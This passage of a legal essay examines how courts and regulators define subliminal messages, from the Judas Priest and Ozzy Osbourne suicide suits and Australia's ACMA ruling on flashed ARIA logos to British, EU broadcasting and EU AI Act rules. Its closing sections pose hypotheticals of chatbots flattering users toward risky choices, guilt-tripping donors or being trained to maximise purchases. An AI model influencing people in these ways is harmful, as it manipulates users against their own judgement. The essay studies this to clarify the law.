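The Wallers insisted that only the master tapes could settle the matter, and CBS and the other defendants provided them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), the parents' own expert, Martin Hall, tested the tapes and found no subliminal message. He called the lyrics "preconscious", meaning that people could hear them but not immediately understand them. A second expert, Victoria Evans, slowed the song down on a Macintosh computer and heard almost the same words. She called them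 subliminal because they were barely audible and not decipherable. She had identified the words by ear, not with the software.

Judge Fitzpatrick could find no precise legal definition of a subliminal message, so he used two dictionaries. He concluded that a message is subliminal only if the listener is "completely unaware that he has heard anything at all". He compared people's attempts to make sense of garbled words to "spotting objects in cloud formations". He also feared that Evans's definition would expose every musician with unintelligible lyrics to a lawsuit.

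This is a strict version of the narrow definition. Fitzpatrick excluded every case in which people notice something but can't tell what it is, so a flicker that a viewer saw but couldn't read would not be a subliminal message. "Do it" would probably have failed his test too, since people playing *Stained Class* presumably heard the breath and the guitar, though not as words. Whitehead had asked whether an ordinary listener could make out the phrase, which is an easier test for a plaintiff to meet.

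Fitzpatrick justified the strict test by saying that a listener who notices something will consciously try to interpret it. That is doubtful as a generalization, because many people enjoy rock songs for years without trying to work out the unclear lyrics. The test is much easier to defend as a way to keep the category of subliminal messages small.

Fitzpatrick also used the definition to decide the free-speech question. He wrote that a true subliminal message would deserve "little, if any" First Amendment protection, because its secrecy makes it resemble misleading advertising. Since he found no such message, "Suicide Solution" had the same protection as other music. The Wallers could overcome that only by showing incitement, which under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* means speech directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. The song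 addressed nobody in particular, and no evidence showed that Osbourne intended anyone's death. The parents hadn't alleged that their son died immediately after listening. Their claims of negligence, nuisance, fraud and invasion of privacy also failed, because each would have imposed liability for protected speech. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the decision in 1992 (*Waller v. Osbourne*).

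These two cases are weak authority for the view that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages. Whitehead was a state trial judge, and his order bound no other court. Fitzpatrick cited the Nevada case, but he had just found no message of the kind his own remark was about.

### Could a ban spare art?

The case for leaving hidden speech unprotected is that people can evaluate, criticise and reject what they consciously perceive, but have no such defence against what they don't. Key's book *Subliminal Seduction* makes this point in a passage that Fitzpatrick quoted. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* applies it to advertising. One reason for protecting advertisements is that they inform buyers, but a hidden message is meant to get around the buyer's judgement.

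Silverglate replies that much ordinary communication works on people without their noticing. Tone of voice and posture change what a sentence means, and an advertiser might put a wedding ring on an actress to suggest security. Film-makers use faint sounds to create the unease that audiences have paid for. If the legality of speech depended on its effect on the audience, speakers couldn't know in advance what the law allowed, and cautious artists would avoid anything doubtful. Silverglate accepts that advertising is different, because it has less constitutional protection and an advertiser who loses one technique can easily switch to another.

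Some of his other arguments are weaker. He suggests that people who enjoy a piece of music are not a captive audience for its hidden messages, but enjoying heavy metal doesn't mean consenting to a hidden command. He also argues that subliminal messages only satisfy desires that people already have. But someone can have a desire and be determined not to act on it, and Shevrin thought a hidden command would be dangerous in exactly that situation.

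Writing a definition is difficult, however. Bills in Congress in 1958 and 1959 never got out of committee. A 1984 California bill would have applied to anyone who knowingly sent the public a hidden message without disclosing it. The American Civil Liberties Union did not approve of subliminal messages, but it opposed the bill because it would have let people sue for invasion of privacy. That bill also died in committee. The federal rule on alcohol advertising included a definition, which covered images or sounds "of a very brief nature" that people can't perceive at a normal level of awareness, so it arguably would not cover a faint image that stayed on the screen throughout a commercial.

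Both lawsuits suggest ways of narrowing a ban. Lawmakers could require intent, which would protect a band if a singer's breath accidentally sounded like a message. They could also limit the ban to messages that listeners are unaware of hearing, which would exclude lyrics that are audible but unclear. Neither limit would protect a horror film director who deliberately hides a face in a dream sequence. To protect that director, lawmakers would have to exempt art or confine the ban to advertising.

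Even a narrow rule can be expensive for defendants who are not found liable. CBS spent hundreds of thousands of dollars defending Judas Priest. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted a company representative who denied that the case would have a "chilling effect" on its business, but a similar case might have had that effect on a small record label.

### The same burdens with a chatbot

For someone harmed after talking with a chatbot, the easiest thing to prove would be that the message existed. If the user or the company kept the conversation, nobody would have to amplify a recording or argue about whether a breath sounded like a word. But text that the user has read is clearly not subliminal under Fitzpatrick's definition. The plaintiff therefore couldn't use the argument that put hidden messages outside the First Amendment's protection, and the company could claim that protection if the court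 accepted that a chatbot's output is speech.

That defence would fit a chatbot less well than an album. The *McCollum* court stressed that recording artists are far from their listeners and can't anticipate the circumstances in which someone will play a song. A chatbot replies to one person, perhaps seconds after that person has described being in despair, and the person could act on the reply soon afterwards. The Osbourne case had neither a particular addressee nor such a short interval between the words and the act.

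Intent would be harder to prove. No employee writes each reply, so a harmful sentence could be as unplanned as the sounds on *Stained Class*. A plaintiff would probably look instead at what the company chose and knew, such as whether it designed the system to prolong conversations or ignored earlier reports of harm. Plaintiffs, including the families who sue over companion chatbots, could also claim product liability, which focuses on whether the product was defective. The Nevada parents also framed their case as product liability, but they still had to address whether someone had put the words on the album on purpose.

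The problem of proving causation would be almost the same. Many people who come to harm after such conversations will already have been in trouble, and a company's lawyers could list the other explanations just as Whitehead did. Unlike the album, a transcript would show what "it" referred to and perhaps how the person's plans developed over several weeks. But it wouldn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The EU ban raises the same problem because it requires a causal link. The user's own account could be sincere but mistaken, as the tape experiment showed. Comparing large groups of users might establish that a certain design makes harm more likely on average, but a court would still have to decide whether the design caused this plaintiff's harm.

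## Single-frame advertising under Australian, British and EU broadcasting rules

A regulator can avoid arguing about causation if its rule prohibits the technique itself. In October 2008 the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's broadcasting regulator, found a national television network in breach for showing sponsors' logos that may not have influenced any viewer. British and EU rules also prohibit hidden messages in broadcasts without requiring proof of harm. The three rules describe the viewer's lack of awareness differently, which matters when some viewers notice the message and others don't.

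### Network Ten's logos

On 28 October 2007, Network Ten broadcast the ARIA Music Awards, the Australian recording industry's annual prizes, and flashed the logos of the programme's sponsors during the nominees' introductions. The logos included those of Big W, Chupa Chups, KFC, Olay, Telstra BigPond and Toyota, according to iTnews' *Channel Ten guilty of subliminal ads* (2008).

Reports differ on how long each logo lasted. *Remembering the subliminal advertising scandal of the 2007 ARIAs* (Jolly, 2017) gives one frame, or a twenty-fifth of a second on Australian television. ACMA apparently counted two frames, or 80 milliseconds. Even one frame lasts more than twice as long as the flashes of faces and houses in the laboratory experiment by Stein and colleagues, so it is unsurprising that some viewers noticed. They contacted Media Watch, a programme about the media on the public broadcaster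 ABC. Its makers called the logos a "beneath-the-surface assault on the senses". ACMA also received several complaints.

Clause 1.8.4 of the Commercial Television Industry Code of Practice 2004 prohibited any technique that "attempts to convey information" to the viewer through messages "below or near the threshold of normal awareness". It applied to programmes, promotions for programmes, station identifications and community service announcements. Commercials weren't on that list, but Ten had put the logos in the programme itself. The clause would presumably have covered a hidden police appeal like the one in Wichita as a community service announcement.

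Ten told Media Watch that it had done nothing wrong. It said the rapid cuts were "creatively consistent with the look and feel of music presentations", and the logos were a different creative treatment "to reinforce the sponsor's association". This was a poor defence under clause 1.8.4. Reminding viewers that Toyota sponsors the awards conveys information, so Ten had more or less conceded that part of the case. It might have done better to argue that the logos were only visual texture and were not meant to convey information.

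ACMA's staff reviewed the material at slow speed and frame by frame. ScreenHub's *ACMA* reports that ACMA found the rapid-cut graphics to be a prohibited technique. It also rejected Ten's claim to have acted in good faith. A reader's comment under Crikey's *Back to the 50s the age and subliminal advertising* (2008) gives one interpretation of ACMA's reasons: Ten had inserted the logos deliberately, the context was commercial rather than artistic, and the network had not shown sound judgement. The commenter added that ACMA had made no finding that Ten meant to control anyone's mind. If that is right, ACMA counted the deliberate insertion against Ten regardless of the effect Ten hoped the logos would have on viewers.

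The remedy was mild. ACMA directed Ten to tell its production staff about the findings, to stop using rapid-cut graphics, and to emphasise the clause in its contracts with outside producers. It considered this proportionate for a first breach of this kind, and warned the industry to expect "significantly heightened compliance measures" next time.

The direction about contracts is useful because ACMA's authority was over broadcasters, not producers. The FCC likewise had no power over the people who made the Husker Du and "RATS" advertisements. A network that has written the clause into its contracts can enforce it against a producer, and will find it harder to claim that nobody had thought about the problem.

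### How "near" deals with viewers who notice

If the Australian code had covered only messages below the threshold, Ten could have used every complaint in its own defence, because anyone who complained about a logo had seen it, which put it above the threshold for that person. James Vance's remark to his school counsellor had the same problem. If a rule covered only messages that nobody perceives, nobody would have reason to invoke it unless an insider talked or someone happened to play the tape slowly.

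The word "near" removes this defence, because a frame that some viewers notice and others miss must be fairly close to the point at which people begin to notice things. The phrase "normal awareness" refers to an ordinary viewer, so ACMA did not have to establish what each complainant could see, and reports of the logos from a few sharp-eyed people would not weaken the case against Ten.

The drawback is that "near" needs an outer limit. A logo on the screen for ten seconds is clearly not near the threshold, so the limit lies somewhere between that and a single frame. ACMA clarified its position to Media Watch within about a week of its finding. *ACMA gives green light for more subliminal ads*, in iTnews, reports that ACMA considered a two-frame flash to be near the threshold but a three-frame flash to be "at or above" it, and therefore allowed. Jonathan Holmes, the presenter of Media Watch,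 commented that in "ACMA's world" something at or above the threshold isn't near it. The programme then showed tongue-in-cheek advertisements for itself at both lengths.

Holmes had a point, because in ordinary English something slightly above a line is near it. If only messages under the threshold can be near it, "near" adds nothing to "below", and the drafter presumably meant it to add something. ACMA's interpretation also partly restores a defence that "near" would otherwise remove, since a broadcaster could again cite the viewers who noticed a frame as evidence that it was "at" the threshold.

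Counting frames is practical because an editor can do it before the broadcast and two investigators will get the same number. But visibility depends on more than duration, as the experiment with faces and houses showed. A pale logo shown for three frames between two bright images could be harder to see than a bold one shown for two frames against black. An advertiser who knew ACMA's number could keep to it and still make the logo as inconspicuous as it liked. The number would work better as a presumption, with anything under three frames counting as a breach and somebody viewing longer flashes to decide whether they are one too.

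### Whether to ban something that may not work

Ten received no penalty, and an editorial in the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* called for a review of the code. In Crikey, Stephen Downes, a market researcher who lectured in advertising at RMIT University, suggested deleting the clause instead. He argued that four decades of studies had repeatedly found no measurable effect of subliminal advertising on consumers. He also accused ACMA of a double standard. It had demanded "unequivocal evidence of a causal link between advertising and obesity" when campaigners wanted limits on advertising because of childhood obesity, but it had no such evidence against one-frame logos.

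The accusation of inconsistency seems fair, but it is a weak argument for repeal. Limits on food advertising would cost broadcasters a lot of money and stop companies from openly saying things they are otherwise free to say. The ban on near-invisible logos costs almost nothing, because a sponsor can always show the logo for longer. It is reasonable to ask for much stronger evidence before limiting food advertising. One of Downes's readers argued instead that today's techniques may be useless, but within 20 years somebody could find one that works. The clause would then already be in place.

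Another reader asked why anyone would use subliminal advertising if it doesn't work. The reason is probably less sinister than the question implies. A comment in the same discussion blamed a young producer or editor trying to be "edgy", and claimed the idea came from Ten's production people rather than the sponsors.

A more serious difficulty is that Ten didn't conceal who its sponsors were. The broadcast acknowledged them conspicuously, in words and pictures, at many other points, so a viewer who missed the flashed Toyota logo could still have known that Toyota was paying. The FCC's 1974 argument, that hidden messages are deceptive whether or not they work, is therefore less persuasive here than in the Husker Du case. Ten's viewers were unaware of some of the logos, but they weren't mistaken about who wanted to influence them or why. At most they were wrong about how often they had seen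 the sponsors' names. The hidden logos are still objectionable, since people can't look away from an advertisement they haven't noticed, but this is a fairly small objection, and a warning seems about right.

### "Aware, or fully aware"

British law contains a much wider description of hidden influence. Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 lists objectives for the standards that Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets for television and radio. Paragraph (l) covers techniques that "exploit the possibility" of conveying a message to an audience, or of "otherwise influencing their minds", without their being "aware, or fully aware ...". DRCF's *Appendix 1*, a set of legal extracts from a forum through which British regulators cooperate on digital matters, includes the paragraph.

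Section 319 requires Ofcom to set out its standards in one or more codes. A rule in Ofcom's Broadcasting Code bans broadcasters from using subliminal techniques, in nearly the same words as the Act.

This provision bans conduct. A broadcaster can exploit a possibility without succeeding, so Ofcom doesn't need evidence that anyone's mind changed. It doesn't need evidence of harm either. Paragraph (h) of the same list already deals with advertising that may be "misleading, harmful or offensive", which suggests that a technique can fall under paragraph (l) without being any of these. Paragraphs (h) to (k) all concern advertising or sponsorship, but paragraph (l) has no such limit, so it would cover a political slogan hidden in a drama, or a frame that an editor slipped into a programme as a joke.

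The words "otherwise influencing their minds" extend the British rule further, because they don't require a message. Suppose a broadcaster added a sound too low to hear to make an audience uneasy. The sound would carry no information, so the Australian clause probably wouldn't apply, but the British rule could. The British rule would also create a problem for the film-makers Silverglate defended, since paragraph (l) makes no exception for art.

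"Fully aware" has much the same effect as "near". When a logo appears for one frame, some people will see a flicker without being able to tell what it was. Judge Fitzpatrick's strict test in the Osbourne case would exclude them, but the British wording includes them because they are not fully aware of what happened. However, "near" describes how strong the message is compared with what people can normally perceive, while "fully aware" describes how much the viewer has understood.

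The hardest words to interpret are "what has occurred". When a logo is flashed on screen, what has occurred is presumably that a logo appeared. But suppose a presenter praises a brand of coffee and viewers don't know that the manufacturer paid for the remark. They have heard every word, but arguably they aren't fully aware of what has occurred. The same could be argued of an advertisement whose cheerful music makes the product seem better than it is, since few viewers notice this effect. Read this way, the paragraph comes close to the broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed, without the conditions on distortion and harm that limit the EU's AI ban. A regulator who enforced the paragraph literally would have to prohibit much ordinary advertising.

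The word "exploit" can sensibly be read to narrow the rule to techniques that depend on people's lack of awareness. Cheerful music may not depend on it, because it may work almost as well on viewers who know exactly why the advertiser chose it. The paid remark about coffee depends on concealment much more, because viewers who knew about the payment would probably discount the praise. This reading requires a judgement about how people would react to being told, which is harder than counting frames, and it leaves Ofcom with a lot of discretion. That discretion is easier to accept in a code for a limited number of broadcasters, who can ask the regulator for its view, than in a law that applies to every business.

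### The EU's undefined word

Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive (2010) prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques, according to the summary in *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). The Directive does not define "subliminal", and the prohibition has no condition about effect or harm. It is therefore a conduct ban, like the Australian and British rules. It is narrower than the British rule because it covers only commercial communications, which include sponsorship as well as ordinary commercials. It would have covered Ten's logos but not the Wichita police message.

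Article 9 separately requires that viewers be able to recognise commercial communications as such, and prohibits surreptitious ones. The paid remark about coffee would fall under these provisions. EU media law thus has one rule for messages that viewers can't perceive and another for messages whose commercial purpose they can't recognise, whereas the British paragraph can be read as covering both. This is a reason to read "subliminal" narrowly in the Directive, since the broad meaning would make the two rules overlap.

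The European Commission's Guidelines on the AI Act, which refer back to the Directive, suggest the same reading in discussing media advertising. According to Radel-Cormann's summary, they describe stimuli that are "too brief or subtle to be noticed", such as text that flashes past during a video too quickly to register consciously. But the Guidelines are non-binding and interpret a different law.

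Directives leave enforcement to the member states. Each state must ensure that media companies under its jurisdiction comply, so in practice a national regulator decides what "subliminal" means when a case arises.

A French case from before the current Directive shows how informal a regulator's response can be. An EU directive of 1989 already prohibited subliminal techniques in television advertising. On 6 December 2001, the channel M6 broadcast an episode of its talent show *Popstars* containing what the French regulator, the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), called "images à caractère subliminal" (images of a subliminal kind). The CSA's *Rapport d'activité 2002* (2003) records that on 27 February 2002 the CSA responded with a recommendation to all channels, to prevent further "dérapages" (lapses) of this kind.

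The CSA evidently took the matter seriously, since it addressed only five recommendations to broadcasters in 2002 and most of the others were about elections. It also had stronger powers, and that year it issued 131 formal notices and imposed 11 sanctions, one of which shortened a Guadeloupe channel's licence by a month. A recommendation to every channel suggests that the CSA, like ACMA six years later, cared mainly about what broadcasters would do next, which makes sense because they can easily give up the technique once people are watching for it.

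### One frame under three rules

The differences in wording are easiest to see side by side.

| Rule | Who must be unaware | Of what | How unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, clause 1.8.4 | A viewer with "normal awareness" | The message | The message is below or near the threshold |
| Britain, section 319 | Viewers or listeners | "What has occurred" | Not aware, or not fully aware |
| EU, Article 9 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

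Suppose a channel shows a sponsor's logo for one frame during an entertainment programme, and a tenth of its million viewers notice it.

The Australian case is straightforward because 900,000 people missed the logo, which is good evidence that it was below the threshold of normal awareness. The 100,000 who noticed it don't change this, though some of them may complain. Even if the threshold were that of more observant viewers, as the channel might argue, the logo would still be near it. One frame is also shorter than the two that ACMA objected to.

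The British rule leads to the same result for a different reason. Ofcom could concentrate on the 900,000 viewers who missed the logo and wouldn't need to decide whose threshold matters. Even among the 100,000 who noticed something, some will have seen only a flash of colour and not been fully aware of what had occurred. The channel's best argument would be that viewers miss things all the time. If 1% of an audience misses a five-second logo because they were looking at their phones, the broadcaster hasn't exploited anything. That argument would clearly fail for a one-frame logo, which nine out of ten viewers missed because it was so brief.

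Under Article 9 the channel would have more room to argue. It could say that a subliminal technique is one that people can't notice, and that 100,000 people noticed this one. A regulator could answer that no stimulus is subliminal for everyone, so the channel's definition would cover almost nothing. The regulator has the better argument, and a flashed logo is a very typical example of a subliminal technique. But the regulator would have to make that argument, which the words "near" and "fully aware" make unnecessary under the Australian and British rules. If half the audience had noticed, regulators in two member states could reasonably disagree.

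The rules differ more clearly if the logo lasts three frames and most viewers see a flash they can't identify. ACMA's clarification would allow it. The British rule would probably prohibit it, because those viewers would not be fully aware of what they had seen. Under Article 9, the answer would depend on whether the national regulator thought a stimulus was subliminal only if viewers missed it altogether, or also if they noticed it but failed to recognise it.

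### What frame-by-frame inspection depends on

ACMA could prove its case easily because Ten had broadcast the same pictures to everyone. A two-hour programme at 25 frames a second contains 180,000 frames, which someone viewing ten a second could check in five hours, and ACMA needed to check only the parts with nominations. It could see whether each frame contained a logo without testing what viewers had perceived, and Ten could check the same frames. One observant viewer could also protect all the others by telling ACMA where to look.

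Streaming services already show different advertisements to different households, and a chatbot produces different content with every reply. If every viewer saw a different programme, a complainant's recording would show only what that person had received. ACMA couldn't find out how many other people, if any, had been shown the same logo by asking for the tape. It would have to rely on whatever records the company had kept.

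The Australian test would also lose much of its usefulness. A broadcaster has to choose one brightness and one duration for an audience whose thresholds vary widely, so a logo that the least sensitive viewers couldn't see might be obvious to many others. A personalised system could in principle estimate each viewer's threshold and show them a version just below it. The logo would still break the rule, since it would be below the threshold for everyone who received it, but the regulator would probably never hear about it because no viewers would notice it and complain.

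Checking compliance would also be harder with a personalised service. ACMA told Ten to stop using rapid-cut graphics, and could check whether it had by watching the network's broadcast of the next ceremony, due on 19 October 2008. With a personalised service, investigators could set up test accounts and record what each one received. But if the service showed a hidden logo to one viewer in a thousand, chosen at random, 500 test accounts would have about a 61% chance of missing it. Investigators would need about 3,000 accounts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more if the service chose its targets by viewing history, because a new account has none. If test accounts weren't enough, the regulator would have to rely on the company's logs, which a rule that only prohibits a technique doesn't require anyone to keep.

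## What counts as a subliminal or manipulative technique under the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Like the EU's broadcasting rules, the proposal used the word "subliminal" without defining it. The first version of the ban applied only to "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm.

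Commission officials illustrated the ban with an inaudible sound played in truck drivers' cabs to keep them driving for longer than is safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought this example bordered on the fantastical. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021), Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager gave the example of a toy that uses a voice assistant to manipulate a child into doing something dangerous. A child can hear a talking toy, so people were already using "subliminal" loosely a day after the proposal. In the officials' briefings, a talking doll illustrated a separate ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of children and certain other groups, so Vestager or the reporter may have confused the two bans.

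### How the ban grew

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared the proposal with a four-condition account of manipulation, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly uses another person's decision-making, for their own ends, by exploiting some vulnerability. The proposal required intent, covertness and physical or psychological harm, but it didn't require that the manipulator gain anything. The harm requirement left out a great deal of manipulation. They also expected companies to evade the intent requirement easily, because few vendors would admit that they meant to distort anyone's behaviour, and sellers of stalking software already disguise it as a way for parents to track their children.

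Other critics objected to the word "subliminal" itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) recommended removing it because it would catch too little, and adding harm to society to the list of harms. *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) sought to expand the idea of subliminal techniques using findings from behavioural science and research on how preferences change. The Center for Data Innovation's *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022) instead doubted that AI needed such a rule at all. It argued that nobody agrees on what "subliminal" means, and that the EU already had rules against subliminal advertising and against "dark patterns", interface designs that impair people's ability to choose freely.

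The legislators kept the word and added to it.

| Text | Techniques | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Subliminal | Required | Physical or psychological |
| Council, late 2022 | Subliminal | Objective or effect | Physical or psychological |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect | Significant harm, including to groups |
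| Final Act, June 2024 | As in Parliament's text | Objective or effect | As in Parliament's text |

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first important change by allowing the ban to apply to techniques that had the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody had that objective. This answered much of the criticism about intent, though the covering note to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) doesn't list it among the main changes to the prohibited practices.

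The European Parliament then added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, interpret this as Parliament acknowledging that a narrow reading of "subliminal" would have protected people too little. They still objected to "purposefully", because a developer could claim to have triggered people's mental shortcuts unintentionally. They suggested replacing it with "invokes", but "purposefully" remained in the final Act.

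Parliament's addition of manipulation and deception to the ban also left much less need to interpret "subliminal" broadly. Before that, subliminal techniques were the only kind the ban named, so anyone worried about chatbots or targeted advertising had a reason to interpret the term that way.

### The case for a broad definition

Before Parliament's amendment, Bermúdez and colleagues worked from the Council's text and gave a legal, a scientific and an ethical argument for a broad definition. Unlike the narrow definition, the broad one covers stimuli that a person perceives, as long as the person is likely to be unaware of the influence attempt, how it works or its effects.

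The legal argument relied on a recital in the Council's text, which mentioned stimuli that people cannot perceive "or other subliminal techniques" that impair their autonomy. The word "other" implies that subliminal techniques include more than imperceptible stimuli. This reading of the draft is hard to fault, but the legislators later changed the phrase. The final version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, says "or other manipulative or deceptive techniques". The only subliminal examples it gives are "audio, image, video stimuli that persons cannot perceive". The words "such as" introduce these examples, so they may not be exhaustive, but the final text supports the narrow definition better than the broad one.

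Some people prefer the narrow definition because psychologists use it. Bermúdez and colleagues' scientific argument is that this definition isn't especially reliable in practice, since thresholds vary and researchers often depend on what people report having perceived. That is true, but the broad definition makes the problem worse. Bermúdez and colleagues themselves say that researchers still need to develop measures for each of its three kinds of unawareness.

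Their ethical argument is the most persuasive. People form many of their beliefs and habits without deliberating, and they remain autonomous partly because they can notice when they are acting against their own values and try to correct it, even if they don't always succeed. They can't try to correct something they haven't noticed. In one experiment they cite, Matz and colleagues showed Facebook users different advertisements for the same make-up retailer. Users with high predicted extroversion saw "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and those with low predicted extroversion saw "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Advertisements that matched the predicted personality led to 50% more purchases, although other researchers have questioned the method. The users could read every word and knew it was an advertisement, but they probably didn't know that the retailer had chosen the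 words to suit their personality.

This explains why hidden targeting is objectionable, but it doesn't follow that "subliminal" is the right word for it. Legislators could also name such techniques separately, as Parliament soon did. Bermúdez and colleagues were in any case offering their definition as an ethical guide for designers, and they say explicitly that it isn't meant to settle what the law requires. (Huawei funded the work, which is worth knowing, though a broad definition of a banned practice is not an obvious favour to a technology company.)

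### The definition in the Guidelines

In paragraph 65 of the Guidelines, the European Commission nevertheless used a definition very close to the broad one. It wrote that subliminal techniques must be capable of influencing a person who remains unaware of the influence, "how it works, or its effects" on their decisions or their "value- and opinion-formation". Bermúdez and colleagues had listed the same three kinds of unawareness in the same order, and had also treated any one as enough, but they wrote "value- and belief-formation". Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, had also recommended the broad definition for the Act. The Commission gives no source for its sentence, so the resemblance doesn't establish where the wording came from.

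Bermúdez and colleagues define subliminal techniques as ones that "aim at" influencing people, while the Commission asks only whether a technique is capable of influencing them, which suits a law that no longer requires intent. Bermúdez and colleagues also wrote that the person is "likely to remain unaware", whereas the Commission wrote "remains unaware". Taken literally, the Commission's wording would make the same technique subliminal for one user but not for another who knew more about persuasion. The Future of Privacy Forum worries about a different criterion, influence on how people form values and opinions, which it considers highly subjective.

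Other parts of the Guidelines fit awkwardly with this definition. In paragraph 64, the Commission describes subliminal techniques as operating "beyond (below or above) the threshold of conscious awareness". But people notice stimuli above that threshold. The Commission may have been thinking of sounds pitched too high to hear, or may have wanted to include techniques that people can perceive. In paragraph 57, it says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines. That is hard to reconcile with choosing the broader of two available definitions.

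A court could therefore reject paragraph 65 by citing the recital and the Commission's advice to interpret the ban narrowly. It would have little practice to guide it. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most member states at a consultation meeting saw no need to amend the list of prohibited practices, but they also said they lacked the practical experience and concrete cases to judge it.

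### Which definition the examples fit

The European Commission gives seven examples of subliminal techniques, and most of them fit the narrow definition. An AI system might flash text or images during a video, play a message at low volume or mask it with other sounds, produce a faint physical sensation, or hide one image inside another. In each case the person is unaware of the stimulus.

A fifth example, "subvisual and subaudible cueing", covers stimuli that the Commission describes as "entirely undetectable by the human senses under normal conditions". A sound that the senses can't detect at all is below the objective threshold and won't influence anyone, so it doesn't meet the Commission's requirement that a technique be capable of influencing behaviour. The example makes sense only if it refers to stimuli that people can't *consciously* detect, but then it adds little to the examples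 of flashed images and quiet sounds.

The other two count only under the broad definition. One is misdirection, in which an AI system draws attention to some things so that people don't notice others. Suppose a shopping assistant describes a discount at length and puts the cancellation fee in a short line underneath. The customer overlooks the fee but reads all about the discount, which is what influences them. They don't realize how the arrangement affects their decision.

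The last example is "temporal manipulation", where the system alters a user's sense of time and makes them impatient or dependent. An app might do this by hiding the clock and loading each new item instantly. The user sees everything on the screen but doesn't realise that an hour has gone by. The narrow definition doesn't cover being unaware of an effect like this.

The Commission could have classified both of these as purposefully manipulative and kept "subliminal" for imperceptible stimuli. The same is true of its separate example of a game that players control with headgear that detects brain activity, in which AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details. The player knows about the headgear but not this use of it, so the example fits the broad definition. Article 5(1)(a) also requires the player to take a decision as a result, and it is less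 clear what that decision is.

Even the narrow definition can easily widen. Zhong and colleagues define subliminal techniques as those that use stimuli below a person's threshold of perception, but they then include "conceptual priming". Their example is Bargh's experiment, in which participants could see the words about old age.

### A chatbot's sentence under the broad definition

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one, and it replies that they don't sound like a person who would be happy standing still. The user knows they are talking to an AI system and can tell that the reply is encouraging, but they probably can't say how it influences them. It might be through flattery, an echo of something they wrote earlier, or just a well-turned phrase.

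Even a language model's developers could record every calculation behind a persuasive reply and still be unable to explain fully why the model produced those words, let alone how they affected a particular reader. If a technique is subliminal whenever people are unaware of how it influences them, then nearly everything persuasive that a language model writes is subliminal.

Bermúdez and colleagues anticipate the objection that their definition is too broad. They first point out that many AI systems, such as those that compress video or manage energy use, don't influence people's decisions in the relevant way. This doesn't answer the objection as it applies to chatbots.

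Their next reply is better. The ban concerns *techniques*, which they understand as methodical procedures that predictably produce certain results, so a feature that leaves people unaware only occasionally, rather than systematically, isn't a subliminal technique. On this reading, one lucky phrase about standing still wouldn't count, but it might count if the chatbot regularly flattered undecided users and this regularly moved them towards the riskier choice without their realising why.

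How much this excludes depends on how detailed a person's understanding has to be. Bermúdez and colleagues think that users of translation software, or even credit-approval systems, are not predictably unaware of how these systems influence them. Hardly any of those users could describe the algorithm, so the standard must be fairly low. Perhaps users only need to know roughly what kind of influence is at work. Someone who reads an argument for changing jobs knows that it is meant to persuade them with reasons, even if they know nothing about neural networks.

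But Bermúdez and colleagues also say that their definition would cover systems that repeatedly test and personalise messages to find the most influential one. This could apply to some chatbots. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their replies, which makes replies like the highly rated ones more common. If the ratings measure how helpful a reply was, the training doesn't select for influence as such. If a company instead trained a sales chatbot on which replies led to a purchase, it would be doing more or less what Bermúdez and colleagues describe. A regulator could probably use the broad definition to distinguish between these two systems, but would need to know how the company trained them.

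Their final argument is that the ban also requires distortion and harm. This is correct, so the advice about the job would almost certainly be lawful. But the argument defends the ban more than the definition. If nearly every persuasive reply counts as subliminal, the term excludes almost nothing, and only the conditions on distortion and harm separate lawful replies from unlawful ones. Companies would also have to check far more systems to find the few that might be unlawful.

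Bermúdez and colleagues accept some of that burden. They propose that developers first ask whether a system predictably influences decisions, then check for each of the three kinds of unawareness, and then ask whether the technique significantly impairs people's ability to act on their own values. Developers would need to assess the risk of harm only if it does, though Bermúdez and colleagues recommend monitoring the system either way because its effects may change with use. This seems a reasonable way to design a chatbot, but it is less suitable as a legal test because almost every chatbot would reach the third step.

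### People who are aware but cannot resist

Recital 29 also covers techniques that people are aware of, if they "can still be deceived or are not able to control or resist them". The Council's 2022 text used similar words to describe subliminal techniques. This was close to a contradiction, because a technique "beyond a person's consciousness" could be one the person was conscious of.

Bermúdez and colleagues point out that a person can be aware that someone is trying to influence them without knowing how the influence works or how it affects them, and that this lack of knowledge can make the influence harder to resist. They also cite research suggesting that people who know about a nudge may still respond to it.

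Their solution doesn't cover every case. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can know they are being manipulated, and give guilt trips as the classic example. Suppose a donor wants to cancel, and the charity's chatbot tells them that a child will go hungry tonight because of them. The donor may know that the chatbot is trying to make them feel guilty, understand how guilt works and notice that it is working. Because the donor is aware of all this, the message isn't subliminal even under the broad definition, but it could easily be manipulative.

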